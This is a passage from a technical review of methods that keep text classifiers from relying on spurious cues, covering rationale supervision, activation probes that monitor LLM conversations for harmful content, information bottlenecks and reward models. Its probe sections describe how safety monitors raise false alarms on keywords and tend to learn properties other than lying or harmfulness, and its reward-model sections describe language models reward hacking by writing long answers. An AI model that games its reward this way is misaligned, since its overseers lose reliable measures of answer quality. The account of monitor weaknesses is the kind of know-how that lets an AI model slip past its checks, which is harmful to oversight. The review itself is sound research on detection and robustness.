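Token labels clearly helped with sentiment. For hedged claims and grammatical errors, word prediction helped about as much as token labels, and it needs no annotation. All of these results are in-domain.

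### Why a network can find the highlights and not use them

Each hidden activation in the standard BERT consists of 768 numbers. Suppose one of them records whether a word expresses a judgement and another records whether the word is "movie", which occurs only in negative training reviews. The token head can use the first and the classification head the second. Both losses will then be low, even though the classification depends entirely on the word "movie".

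The token loss can't prevent this, because its gradient with respect to the classification head's weights is zero. It makes information about the highlights available without requiring the classification head to use it. In sentiment data, "tedious" and "gripping" also get the same mark, so the token head can do its job without distinguishing praise from criticism. (Rei and Søgaard avoided this by training separate models for positive and negative sentiment.)

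In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) cite a 2022 comparison by Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues in which attention supervision worked better than joint training. They suggest that either the token head learned too little from the rationales or the classification did not fully use what the head had learned.

Computing the text's score from the token scores connects the two more closely. In Rei and Søgaard's model, token probabilities of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.94 give "tedious" 94% of the attention. As with attention supervision, though, the vector for "tedious" may already contain information about "movie". Dividing each probability by the sum also discards how high the probabilities are overall. If all four tokens have a probability of 0.02, each gets 25% of the attention, and the classification head makes its prediction as usual even though the token head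 classified none of them as relevant.

A stricter design computes the text's score only by averaging its token scores, though each token score can still depend on the surrounding words. An even stricter design hides the irrelevant words before the classifier processes the text.

### Which rationales help

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) studied this last design. One BERT selects which tokens to keep, and a second BERT classifies the text with the other tokens replaced by a blank token. The combined loss has the same form as in joint training, with the selector in place of the token head. The second BERT can't use the replaced words, but if the two networks train together, the selector could still leak the answer. It processes the whole text, so it could keep an irrelevant word as a signal for one class.

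The three tasks, MultiRC (reading comprehension), FEVER (fact-checking against Wikipedia) and e-SNLI, all involve comparing a statement with a passage.

They first gave an ordinary BERT only the human rationales from MultiRC. Its accuracy rose to 74%, from 68% with the full text. BERT answered 26% of the questions wrongly from the rationales, and it had answered 27% of those correctly from the full text. Switching to rationales therefore changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right.

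Removing about 40% of the highlighted tokens cancelled the benefit, while adding the same number of irrelevant tokens had much less effect. Carton and colleagues therefore tried giving highlighted tokens up to five times the weight of others in the token loss. They also tried selecting whole sentences, and tagging tokens as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. The table shows accuracy.

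| Training | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Selector trained on rationales, standard loss | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best modified version | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

The gains on MultiRC and FEVER are statistically significant, but the gain on e-SNLI is not. Each best version came from a search over 72 combinations of settings (36 for e-SNLI), which may have inflated the gains slightly.

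The three most accurate versions all tagged the tokens instead of hiding them. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that tagging only weakly guarantees that the classifier uses the important tokens. These versions therefore have the same weakness as joint training. The experiments also measured only in-domain accuracy.

Carton and colleagues tried to ignore unhelpful rationales by training the selector only on those from which BERT could predict the correct label. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI, and barely changed on MultiRC. They suggest the selector had too few rationales left to learn from.

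On e-SNLI, a correct prediction is also a poor sign that a rationale is useful. After training on rationales, BERT classified nearly all pairs correctly from them. The annotators had received different highlighting instructions for each class, so their choice of words is an annotation artifact that can reveal the label.

### Fourteen tasks and four models

Kamp and colleagues made the broadest comparison of what models can learn from rationales. They used BERT, its newer relative ModernBERT, and two left-to-right models, Pythia and GPT-Neo. All four have between 110 and 160 million parameters.

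They derived 14 tasks from six datasets. Two tasks were to recognise arguments, one with the same topics in training and testing and one with different topics. The others covered sentiment, inference, hate speech (with two ways of combining the annotators' highlights), and whether a sentence contains a certain type of phrase or name. In the phrase and name tasks, the rationale was the phrase or name itself.

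They trained classifiers with an attention loss on the last layer, and separate models that only predicted which tokens belonged to the rationale. The experiment shows whether models that are good at finding the rationale also benefit from training on it. Because the models were separate, it doesn't show whether a shared token head helps classification.

Averaged over three runs, attention supervision improved F1 on eight of the 14 tasks for ModernBERT, seven for Pythia, and six each for BERT and GPT-Neo. Kamp and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval for each change in F1. Only ten of the 27 gains had an interval entirely above zero, five of them for BERT and none for GPT-Neo. In six other cases, the interval was entirely below zero, meaning supervision made results worse. These counts are approximate because three runs are very few for estimating such intervals.

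BERT's largest gain was on arguments about new topics, where F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 1% on familiar topics, from 0.81 to 0.82. A classifier can recognise arguments about familiar topics from topic words, but those words don't help with new topics, so this is the pattern to expect if the rationales had reduced BERT's reliance on them.

This result did not hold for the other models. The next table shows their F1 on new topics relative to a baseline. For finding the rationale, the baseline gives every token the more common label, and for classification it is the same model without attention supervision.

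| Model | Finding the rationale | Classification with attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.57 | 1.14 |
| Pythia | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| ModernBERT | 1.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.74 | 0.97 |

BERT was the worst at finding the rationale, but it was the only model whose classification improved. So a model can learn the token labels well without classifying better as a result.

ModernBERT had the largest relative gain, 22% on hate speech, but its F1 started at only 0.50. Supervision raised it to 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without supervision.

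That gain came from highlights that included every token any annotator had marked. Using only the tokens that all annotators had marked produced a gain of 14%, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that disputed tokens are useful. However, the scores without supervision differed between the two conditions, even though the texts and class labels were the same. With supervision, ModernBERT scored about 0.61 with the disputed tokens and 0.62 without them, so the difference in gains probably reflects variation between training runs.

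### Does a sufficient rationale help more?

A rationale is sufficient if the classifier can predict the label from it alone. Kamp and colleagues measured this for each text by subtracting the correct class's probability given only the rationale from its probability given the full text:

sufficiency score = p(correct class | full text) − p(correct class | rationale)

If the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, the score is 0.05, so the rest of the text adds little. A high score means the rationale alone is not enough. A negative score means the rest of the text made the prediction worse.

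They expected larger gains from attention supervision where scores were low. Across the six datasets, the correlation for BERT was −0.49, in the expected direction but far from significant (p = 0.33). For the other models, it was weak or absent. The score was also unrelated to how well models could find the rationale.

For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected. In the task where supervision helped BERT most, the supervised classifier's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. The researchers conclude that the score measures the influence of the surrounding text, not how informative the rationale is, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

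Much of this pattern follows from the formula. A score above 0.5 requires the correct class to have a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and with two classes that means the prediction is correct. A score below −0.5 likewise requires a wrong prediction. Kamp and colleagues observed both thresholds in the argument data. The correlation between high scores and correct predictions is therefore not evidence of which rationales are worth training on.

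### Probes and copied labels

Unlike joint training, training a probe doesn't change the hidden activations, because a probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. Developers now use probes to monitor large language models for harmful conversations. The model already computes the activations, so running a probe takes very little extra compute.

The simplest probe gives each token a score s_i = w · h_i + b and combines these into a score for the text. Training can proceed in two ways. If only the text has a label y, the developer can copy it to every token:

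copied-label loss = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y, s_i)

If the tokens have labels t_i of their own, the loss compares each score with its own label:

token-label loss = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(t_i, s_i)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. Copying labels turns topic words into spurious cues. Suppose "virus" occurs 1,000 times in the training data, 900 of them in harmful conversations but only 50 in passages that are themselves harmful. A probe that had to judge the word without context would learn to output a probability of 0.9 from the copied labels and 0.05 from the token labels. Copying labels causes little bias for neutral words such as "the", which is equally common in both kinds of conversation and would get 0.5, favouring neither class.

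This may explain why copied labels often work well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained token classifiers to remove unwanted content from language models' training data. Classifiers trained on labels copied from whole documents or sentences were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for individual tokens. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) trained probes for stylistic properties with both token and text labels. It trained one type of probe with per-token cross-entropy and another with a loss that only requires positive examples to score higher than negative ones.

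### Probes that react to keywords

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false alarms without token labels. Their probes monitor conversations about biological and chemical weapons, which share much of their vocabulary with legitimate science. Only whole conversations have labels, but the probe must produce a score after every token so that it can stop a harmful answer early.

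An earlier method, SWiM, averages the token scores in a sliding window of 16 tokens and gives the windows with the highest scores most of the weight in training. A few alarming words can therefore determine the result. He and colleagues made two changes. They average the eight highest-scoring windows to get the conversation's score, and for harmless conversations they add a penalty on the variance of the window scores:

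total loss = classification loss + λ × (1 − y) × variance

Here y is 1 for harmful conversations and 0 for harmless ones, and λ is 0.01. The variance gives more weight to windows with high scores. The penalty is a prior that harmless texts should not produce isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations too made the results worse, presumably because the evidence of harm in them is often scattered.

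The eight highest-scoring windows can all get their scores from the same word, rather than from separate pieces of evidence. Suppose one keyword has a score of 32 and all other tokens have zero. A new window starts at each token, so the keyword normally falls in 16 windows, each with an average score of 2.

The changes nevertheless improved results. The table shows a version of AUC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, given as a percentage and averaged over two biological test sets.

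| Training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWiM | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Eight highest windows and variance penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

He and colleagues also report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful conversations detected at a 1% false-positive rate. They probably mean percentage points, since the 16.80% gain they report for the measure in the table is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15. Ordinary AUC was already 97.4% with SWiM and rose to 98.2%.

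On Llama 3.1, the probe performed about as well as a fine-tuned language model, which scored 82.4. The probe had 262,000 trained parameters, compared with about 90 million for the fine-tuned model. On a broader collection of high-stakes conversations, the probe scored 66.5 and the fine-tuned model scored 74.0.

In one of the two biological test sets, the harmful and harmless conversations are all about biology, so topic words are less useful for telling them apart. On this set, the new probe scored 68.3 with Llama 3.1, compared with 53.5 for the best earlier probe. This is fairly good evidence that the new probe relied on more than the topic.

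For the most direct test, He and colleagues had a language model put 64 alarming biological terms into harmless requests, such as crossword clues and typo corrections, and kept 448 prompts after filtering. Every probe and the fine-tuned model did worse on these prompts than on the main tests. The new probe beat SWiM by only 1.5 points of AUC on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 on Qwen3, and another probe beat it on both models. Most probes, including the new one, still raised false alarms on conversations about a game in which the player spreads a plague.

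Test sets can control for topic more strictly by pairing a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, did this in three of four test sets for harmful replies. A probe that reacts only to the prompt's topic scores at chance on such pairs. Probes trained on data from the same sources as the tests reached an average AUC of at least 0.984 over the four sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the replies without relying on the prompt, but whether a probe uses it depends on its training.

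### Which of two features a probe learns

In August 2026, researchers measured which of two features a classifier learns when both fit the training labels equally well. For example, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose and then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. They used 37 features, ranging from language and capital letters to lying and sycophancy. These formed 663 usable pairs, and training on both ways of combining each pair gave 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model.

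A single number per feature, its strength, predicted most outcomes. In pairs of features not used to estimate the strengths, the stronger feature won 96.5% of the time with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning. The probes used each passage's average activation, and their results have a simple geometric explanation.

Let d_A be the difference that feature A makes to the average activation, and d_B the difference that feature B makes. The two training classes differ in both features, so their averages differ by d_A + d_B, and a simple probe scores texts along that direction. A test passage with feature A from one class and feature B from the other lies (d_A − d_B)/2 from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is

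(d_A + d_B) · (d_A − d_B)/2 = (|d_A|² − |d_B|²)/2

If the lengths of d_A and d_B are 3 and 1, the score is 4 and the probe follows A. The probe follows whichever feature moves the average activation further, regardless of what the developer intended the labels to mean. The measured strengths for probes matched this explanation well, but fine-tuned classifiers depended much less on these lengths.

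The strongest features included language and the replacement of letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, so a safety probe is especially likely to learn some other property that differs between its two classes.

Dilution is unlikely to be the main cause. A lie in a single sentence affects few tokens, so it might barely change the average, and labelling only those tokens would solve that problem. However, when the researchers made the losing feature more intense, for instance by making every sentence an outrageous lie, the probe's log-odds moved by only 0.22 on average, whereas contests were often decided by 5 to 20. More precise token labels therefore might not help much.

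Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped fine-tuning. It hardly affected probes, even though the language model processed the instruction before the passage. With a 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked for fine-tuning even when that feature was lying, and harmfulness became a stronger feature.

The researchers left much of the coding to AI tools and did not review the code in detail. They think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, but give the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. They are most concerned about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The strengths also did not carry over straightforwardly from two features to six.

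The training data in the main contests were an extreme case, because the two features always occurred together. After one of the missing combinations was added, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, classifiers labelled the other missing combination correctly in 69% of cases. Adding examples this way failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger, and most of these failures involved safety-relevant behaviours such as lying.

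## Limiting what the hidden representation can carry

An information bottleneck is a layer trained to pass on as little information about the text as the task allows. Researchers hope it will leave out spurious features. Unlike token labels and added examples, it doesn't require anyone to know which feature the classifier should use.

### From mutual information to a loss

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains ln 2 = 0.69 nats if both answers are equally likely. For a text X, its label Y and the vector Z that the classification head receives, an ideal bottleneck minimises

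β × I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

A higher β means stronger compression. Neither quantity is practical to compute for a neural network, so *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces both with bounds that ordinary training can optimise. This method can be applied to BERT.

1. Extra layers turn the summary vector into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of K numbers. The text's representation is now a Gaussian distribution p(z|x) instead of a single point.
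2. The network draws a sample z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is in ε, so training can still compute gradients for μ and σ.
3. The classification head predicts the label from z. Accurate predictions are only possible if z contains information about the label, so reducing the usual cross-entropy loss raises a lower bound on I(Z; Y).
4. I(X; Z) is the average KL divergence of p(z|x) from p(z), the distribution of z over all texts. Computing p(z) would mean averaging over every possible text, so a simpler distribution r(z), the prior, takes its place.

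The substitution in the last step can only overestimate the information, because

average KL[p(z|x), r(z)] = I(X; Z) + KL[p(z), r(z)]

and the last term is never negative. It is zero only if the prior matches p(z). The loss for one text is therefore

total loss = −log q(y|z) + β × KL[p(z|x), r(z)]

where q(y|z) is the probability that the head gives to the correct class.

Suppose z is a single number and r(z) is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The divergence is then

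KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A text with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 2.32 nats to the penalty. About 95% of its samples lie between 1 and 3, so the head can easily distinguish it from a text with a mean of −2. A text with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9 adds only 0.03 nats, but its samples look much like those of any other text near zero. Training therefore adds noise to the representation and moves it towards zero, except where the information improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

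### Fixed and trained priors

Most of this research uses a fixed standard normal prior. *Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses one for text classification, and the work on reward models described below uses one too. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) uses a Gaussian prior with mean μ₀ and variance Σ₀, but does not state whether training changes them.

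The choice of prior can change the penalty even when z contains no information about the text. If z had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for every text, a standard normal prior would still give a penalty of 2.32 nats. A trained prior could match that mean and standard deviation, reducing the penalty to zero.

But the network can also avoid the penalty under a fixed prior, by shifting and rescaling its outputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence between two Gaussians stays the same when both are shifted and rescaled in the same way, and the classification head can compensate for the change. Training the prior's mean and variance may make learning easier, but it should hardly affect the lowest loss the network can reach.

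Neither version measures information exactly. Suppose half the texts have a mean of 2 and half have a mean of −2, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sample reveals which half a text belongs to, which is 0.69 nats of information. The penalty is 2.32 nats with the standard normal prior and 1.42 with the best trained Gaussian. The network can also reach 1.42 with the fixed prior by shrinking the means to ±0.97 and the standard deviation to 0.24. The remaining excess arises because a single bell curve can't match two separate clusters. A more flexible prior, such as a generative model of activations, could reduce it.

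### VIBERT

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined BERT with a bottleneck, mainly to prevent overfitting when there is little training data, and called the result VIBERT. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs. IMDB contains film reviews in two classes, and Yelp contains restaurant reviews in five.

| Training examples | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, VIBERT | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, VIBERT | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, VIBERT | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, VIBERT |
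|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58.70 | 61.42 | 49.93 | 53.58 | 78.96 | 83.05 | 41.60 | 42.30 |
| 1,000 | 74.69 | 75.84 | 65.21 | 66.41 | 84.80 | 85.03 | 46.77 | 48.03 |
| 6,000 | 80.85 | 81.29 | 73.11 | 74.22 | 86.98 | 87.15 | 51.86 | 51.34 |

The bottleneck helped most with 200 examples and made little difference with 6,000. Part of the benefit came from the layers VIBERT adds to reduce BERT's 768 numbers to a few hundred or fewer, rather than from the compression loss. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested these layers without that loss, by setting β to zero, on three other small datasets. On RTE, an inference dataset with 2,500 training pairs, accuracy was 67.93% for BERT, 69.63% with the extra layers and 70.53% with the compression loss as well. The extra layers therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain on RTE, and for between half and four fifths on the other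 two datasets.

VIBERT also transferred better than BERT. When both were trained on 6,000 SNLI pairs and tested on 15 inference datasets, VIBERT did better on 13 of them, with an average gain of 5.51 points over all 15. After training on 6,000 MultiNLI pairs, it again did better on 13, with an average gain of 3.83 points. Weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's weights close to their pretrained values, gained only 0.99 and 0.93 points.

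These averages overstate how well VIBERT would do on an unfamiliar source, because the researchers chose the settings for each test dataset that worked best on labelled validation data from that same dataset. They chose from 22 combinations of settings for VIBERT and seven for weight decay, but had no comparable choice for plain BERT. The 15 datasets also include test data from the training source, although leaving out SNLI and its hard part would raise the first average to about 6 points.

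Some of the largest gains are hard to interpret. VIBERT gained 15.5 points on SPR, an inference dataset with two labels, after training on SNLI. For such datasets, "neutral" and "contradiction" were merged into a single class. If one of the two classes is more common, a classifier can improve simply by predicting it more often. VIBERT scored 65.68% on SPR after training on SNLI and 65.61% after MultiNLI, which would be a surprising coincidence if it had learned different things from the two sources.

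Better evidence about artifacts comes from comparing the model's score on each full test set with its score on the hard subset, which contains the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. If the bottleneck reduced reliance on artifacts, the gap between the two scores should shrink.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, all pairs | BERT, hard part | BERT, gap | VIBERT, all pairs | VIBERT, hard part | VIBERT, gap |
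|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 80.5 | 65.7 | 14.8 | 81.8 | 68.4 | 13.5 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 61.8 | 46.3 | 15.5 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 13.6 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 72.7 | 59.7 | 13.0 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 13.5 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 64.3 | 57.0 | 7.3 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 7.6 |

The gap shrank by one or two points after training on SNLI and grew slightly after training on MultiNLI. VIBERT became more accurate on hard pairs, but mostly because it became more accurate in general.

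Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got a much more favourable result from a probe trained to predict the label from the networks' vectors for hypotheses without premises. On SNLI validation data, its accuracy was 53.7% with BERT's vectors and 36.7% with VIBERT's, where guessing would give about 33%. On MultiNLI the figures were 44.7% and 36.4%. They conclude that VIBERT removes nearly all of the bias.

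The probe could have failed even if VIBERT uses artifacts in complete pairs. Neither network saw a hypothesis alone during training, so VIBERT may encode one poorly. The probe on VIBERT also learned from noisy samples, while BERT's vectors had no added noise. A gap of more than 13 points between all pairs and hard ones is difficult to reconcile with a representation almost free of artifacts, although hard pairs may be more difficult for other reasons too.

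Wu and colleagues found smaller improvements on new domains. Their bottleneck raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.5% for sentiment and from 87.5% to 88.6% for detecting deceptive texts. A method with no bottleneck, which split the summary vector into several vectors and penalised the distances between them, reached 89.2% and 88.7%.

### Are artifacts redundant?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue that compression should remove artifacts. They reason that people can solve the task without artifacts, so artifacts must be redundant once the classifier has the genuine features. They also suppose that many superficial features are needed to match the accuracy of a few genuine ones. The most concise representation that solves the task would then contain the genuine features and not the artifacts.

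A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a task has two equally common classes and two yes-or-no features. A spurious cue agrees with the label in 95% of training texts, a genuine feature agrees in 90%, and their errors are independent. The table shows how many nats of information z contains if it includes each feature either fully or not at all.

| Contents of z | Information about the text | Information about the label |
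|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine feature only | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Cue only | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Both | 1.10 | 0.57 |

The ideal bottleneck minimises β times the second column minus the third. The cue and the genuine feature have the same value in the second column, but the cue contains more information about the label, so keeping only the genuine feature is never optimal. The representation z contains both features when β is below about 0.2, only the cue when β is between 0.2 and 0.71, and neither when β is higher. Moderate compression therefore removes the genuine feature and makes the classifier rely entirely on the cue.

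The argument does hold if the genuine feature is always right. That feature then contains 0.69 nats about the label, and adding the cue would make the representation carry more information without improving any prediction, so even the slightest compression removes the cue. In general, an artifact is redundant only if it adds nothing to the genuine features *that the network has learned to compute*. A person may be able to do without artifacts, but BERT trained on 6,000 SNLI pairs got only 66% of the hard pairs right, so artifacts could still add a lot to what it had learned.

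The number of artifacts doesn't support the argument either. The bottleneck comes after BERT's layers, which can combine "nobody", "no", "never" and hundreds of other cues into one number that indicates contradiction. The loss depends on how much information that number contains, regardless of how many words or how much computation produced it.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) show in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that if the input fully determines the label, every level of compression has a trivial optimal solution. One such solution passes on the label but randomly erases it some of the time. An encoder that works out the label from artifacts can then send the same signal as one that works it out from meaning, so both get the same loss.

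VIBERT's settings make it unlikely that compression removed many useful cues. In the experiments with up to 6,000 examples, β started at 0.0001 or less and rose in proportion to the number of passes through the data. Over 25 passes, it never exceeded 0.0025. In the example above, such a weak penalty would leave both features in place. Less overfitting more plausibly explains most of VIBERT's gains.

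*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a different form of compression to help explain when classifiers rely on simple cues. It adds the number of bits in the shortest description of a rule to the number needed to record the labels once the rule is known. If a genuine rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a cue but saves 0.1 bits per example, its total is smaller only after 20,000 examples.

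They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. When colour was a simple but less reliable cue, networks used colour when trained on little data and the digit's shape when trained on more. When the cue was instead a large set of watermarks to memorise, networks used shape first and switched to the watermarks with more data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

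Many artifacts in inference data are simple, such as a few negation words, so under this theory they should dominate when the training set is small. However, the theory concerns the complexity of the rule that an ordinary network learns, while VIBERT limits the information in each text's representation, so the theory doesn't directly predict how VIBERT will behave. The experiments also used only images.

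### A limit on how many sentences pass

A compressed vector doesn't show which words the classifier can still use. Researchers have also applied bottlenecks to smaller parts of a text. *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (Li and Eisner, 2019) compresses the vectors of individual words to help a program analyse grammar. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the Gaussian with a mask that keeps or blocks whole sentences.

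One BERT, the explainer, gives each sentence j a probability θ_j of passing. The mask then includes or excludes each sentence at random according to its probability. A second BERT, the predictor, classifies the text using only the sentences that pass. The prior is that each sentence passes with a fixed probability π, and the loss is

total loss = −log q(y | passed sentences) + β × Σ_j KL_j

KL_j = θ_j ln(θ_j/π) + (1 − θ_j) ln((1 − θ_j)/(1 − π))

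With π = 0.2, the penalty is ln 5 = 1.61 nats for a sentence that always passes and ln 1.25 = 0.22 for one that never passes. For a text of ten sentences, the total is 5.0 nats if two pass and eight are blocked, and 16.1 if all ten pass. A random choice cannot be differentiated directly, so Paranjape and colleagues train with a smooth approximation of the mask. At test time they keep a fixed share π of the sentences, those with the highest probabilities of passing.

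Training the prior is much riskier here than with a Gaussian. If π rises to nearly 1, the explainer can pass every sentence with almost no penalty, and the predictor gets the full text. When Paranjape and colleagues made π trainable, the mask let through 98% of the sentences in film reviews and 96% in FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. Adding another penalty, proportional to π, reduced these shares to 45% and 14%, but the developer then has to choose its size.

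Token labels, here highlighted sentences, can supervise the mask. To do this, Paranjape and colleagues replaced the KL term with a loss that rewards a high passing probability for each highlighted sentence. As they write it, the loss has no term for the other sentences, so the highlights serve only as "use" labels. The limit on sentences at test time still keeps the selection short. The table shows F1 averaged over five runs.

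| Text available to the predictor | Film reviews | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.0 | 89.5 | 66.8 |
| Mask with a penalty on the number of sentences above a limit | 81.8 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| Mask with the sparse prior | 84.0 | 84.7 | 62.1 |
| Mask trained on highlights for 25% of the texts | 85.4 | 88.8 | 66.4 |
| Human highlights only, in training and testing | 97.0 | 91.8 | 76.6 |

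Highlighting a quarter of the texts almost closed the gap with classifiers that read the full text on FEVER and MultiRC, but not on film reviews. The sparse prior worked slightly better than directly penalising the number of sentences, and it let through close to the intended share of sentences. On MultiRC, where the target was 25%, the prior let through 26% and the direct penalty 11%.

None of this shows that the predictor relied less on spurious features, because all the tests were in-domain. A sparse prior limits how much text passes but does not control which text. A spurious cue in one sentence fits easily within that limit, and training favors passing the sentence if it predicts the label well. Supervision with highlights can direct the mask to other sentences, but even a highlighted sentence may contain a cue such as "movie".

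Paranjape and colleagues' own examples include such errors. The classifier labelled a negative review of a film sequel positive because it relied on sentences praising the original film. It also judged that a document supported a claim about "unforced" labour, apparently because the document mentioned "forced" labour.

### Reward models and the length of answers

Researchers now apply the bottleneck to reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model gives an answer a score r. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and the probability that it assigns to the preferred answer winning is

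p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))

A reward model is an ordinary two-class classifier, so it can learn spurious features. For example, people often prefer detailed answers, and the model may learn to favour length instead of detail. The consequences are worse than in most classifiers because developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn to write long answers that are no better, a form of *reward hacking*.

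*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a Gaussian bottleneck with a fixed standard normal prior between the language model's layers and the final score. The loss includes a KL term, weighted by β, for each of the two answers being compared. Of the settings tested, a 128-dimensional bottleneck with β = 0.1 worked best.

They first ran a simulation in which a larger reward model replaced human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, after reversing a quarter of them to imitate human disagreement. When they trained a language model against an ordinary smaller reward model, the smaller model's score kept rising while the larger model's score eventually fell. When the smaller model had the bottleneck, both scores rose.

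In the experiment with real human preferences, GPT-4 compared the resulting chatbots on requests for help. The chatbot trained with the bottleneck won 54.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%. When the second chatbot's training also included the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model, the bottleneck chatbot won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

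Miao and colleagues also measured the length of answers on twelve datasets and found that the bottleneck made them considerably shorter. They treat this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. But if reward hacking makes answers too long, any method that reduces it should shorten them, even if the representation still encodes length. A more direct test would compare scores for answers that are equally correct but differ in length.

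*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses that criterion. It takes mathematics problems, lengthens the correct answers without making them wrong, and checks whether a reward model then scores an incorrect answer higher. It also cites work showing that length is not purely spurious, since longer answers can contain more useful information, and that existing methods often overcorrect.

A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same prior and adds a second penalty while the language model trains. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking tended to have bottleneck representations far from those of the original model's answers. The penalty grows with this distance, adjusted for how much the original answers' representations vary in each direction.

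The follow-up tested four language models with seven or eight billion parameters and reports consistent improvements, but the bottleneck alone did not always beat the usual penalty. With Qwen2.5, on requests that might lead to harm, the bottleneck won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model plus that penalty and lost 37.8%. On requests for help, it won 62.1% and lost 14.7%. With the new penalty added, it won 33.9% of comparisons on potentially harmful requests and lost 27.1%.

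In an independent comparison, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found a more serious failure. When a language model was trained on mathematics with InfoRM's reward, its accuracy collapsed. The model often stopped before completing its solution or left out the required box around the final answer. The comparison used InfoRM's recommended settings. A general penalty on information can remove features that the task needs, and the bottleneck may have discarded information about whether an answer was complete, although the paper did not test this.

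### Compressing a named cue instead

In the example with two features, it would help to penalise only the information that z contains about the cue. The genuine feature has 0.29 nats of information about the cue, because the two usually agree, and the cue itself has 0.69. If the penalty's weight λ is below 0.51, the best z still contains both features. Between 0.51 and 1.28, z contains only the genuine one, and above 1.28 it contains neither. This penalty makes the desired solution possible, but someone has to name the cue and choose a suitable λ.

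*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) applies this approach to biases such as length and reports the same pattern. With λ = 0.1, the rewards still correlated strongly with the unwanted attribute. With λ = 1, the correlation fell substantially and accuracy on a standard test of reward models was highest. With λ = 10, the correlation was minimal but accuracy dropped sharply.

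Other evidence favours targeted methods. *IR³* (2026) identifies which features cause reward hacking and then suppresses them. This reduced the difference between the learned reward and a more reliable one from 1.86 to 0.41, while a simple length penalty reduced it only to 1.32. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects the language model's training towards the biases that remain.

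## Priors learned from other data

Marking every token by hand takes a long time. Instead, a developer can fit a second model that predicts which tokens should matter, then train the classifier to match its predictions. If a_i is the classifier's attribution or attention for token i, and m_i is the information the second model g has about that token, the loss is

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ_i distance(a_i, g(m_i))

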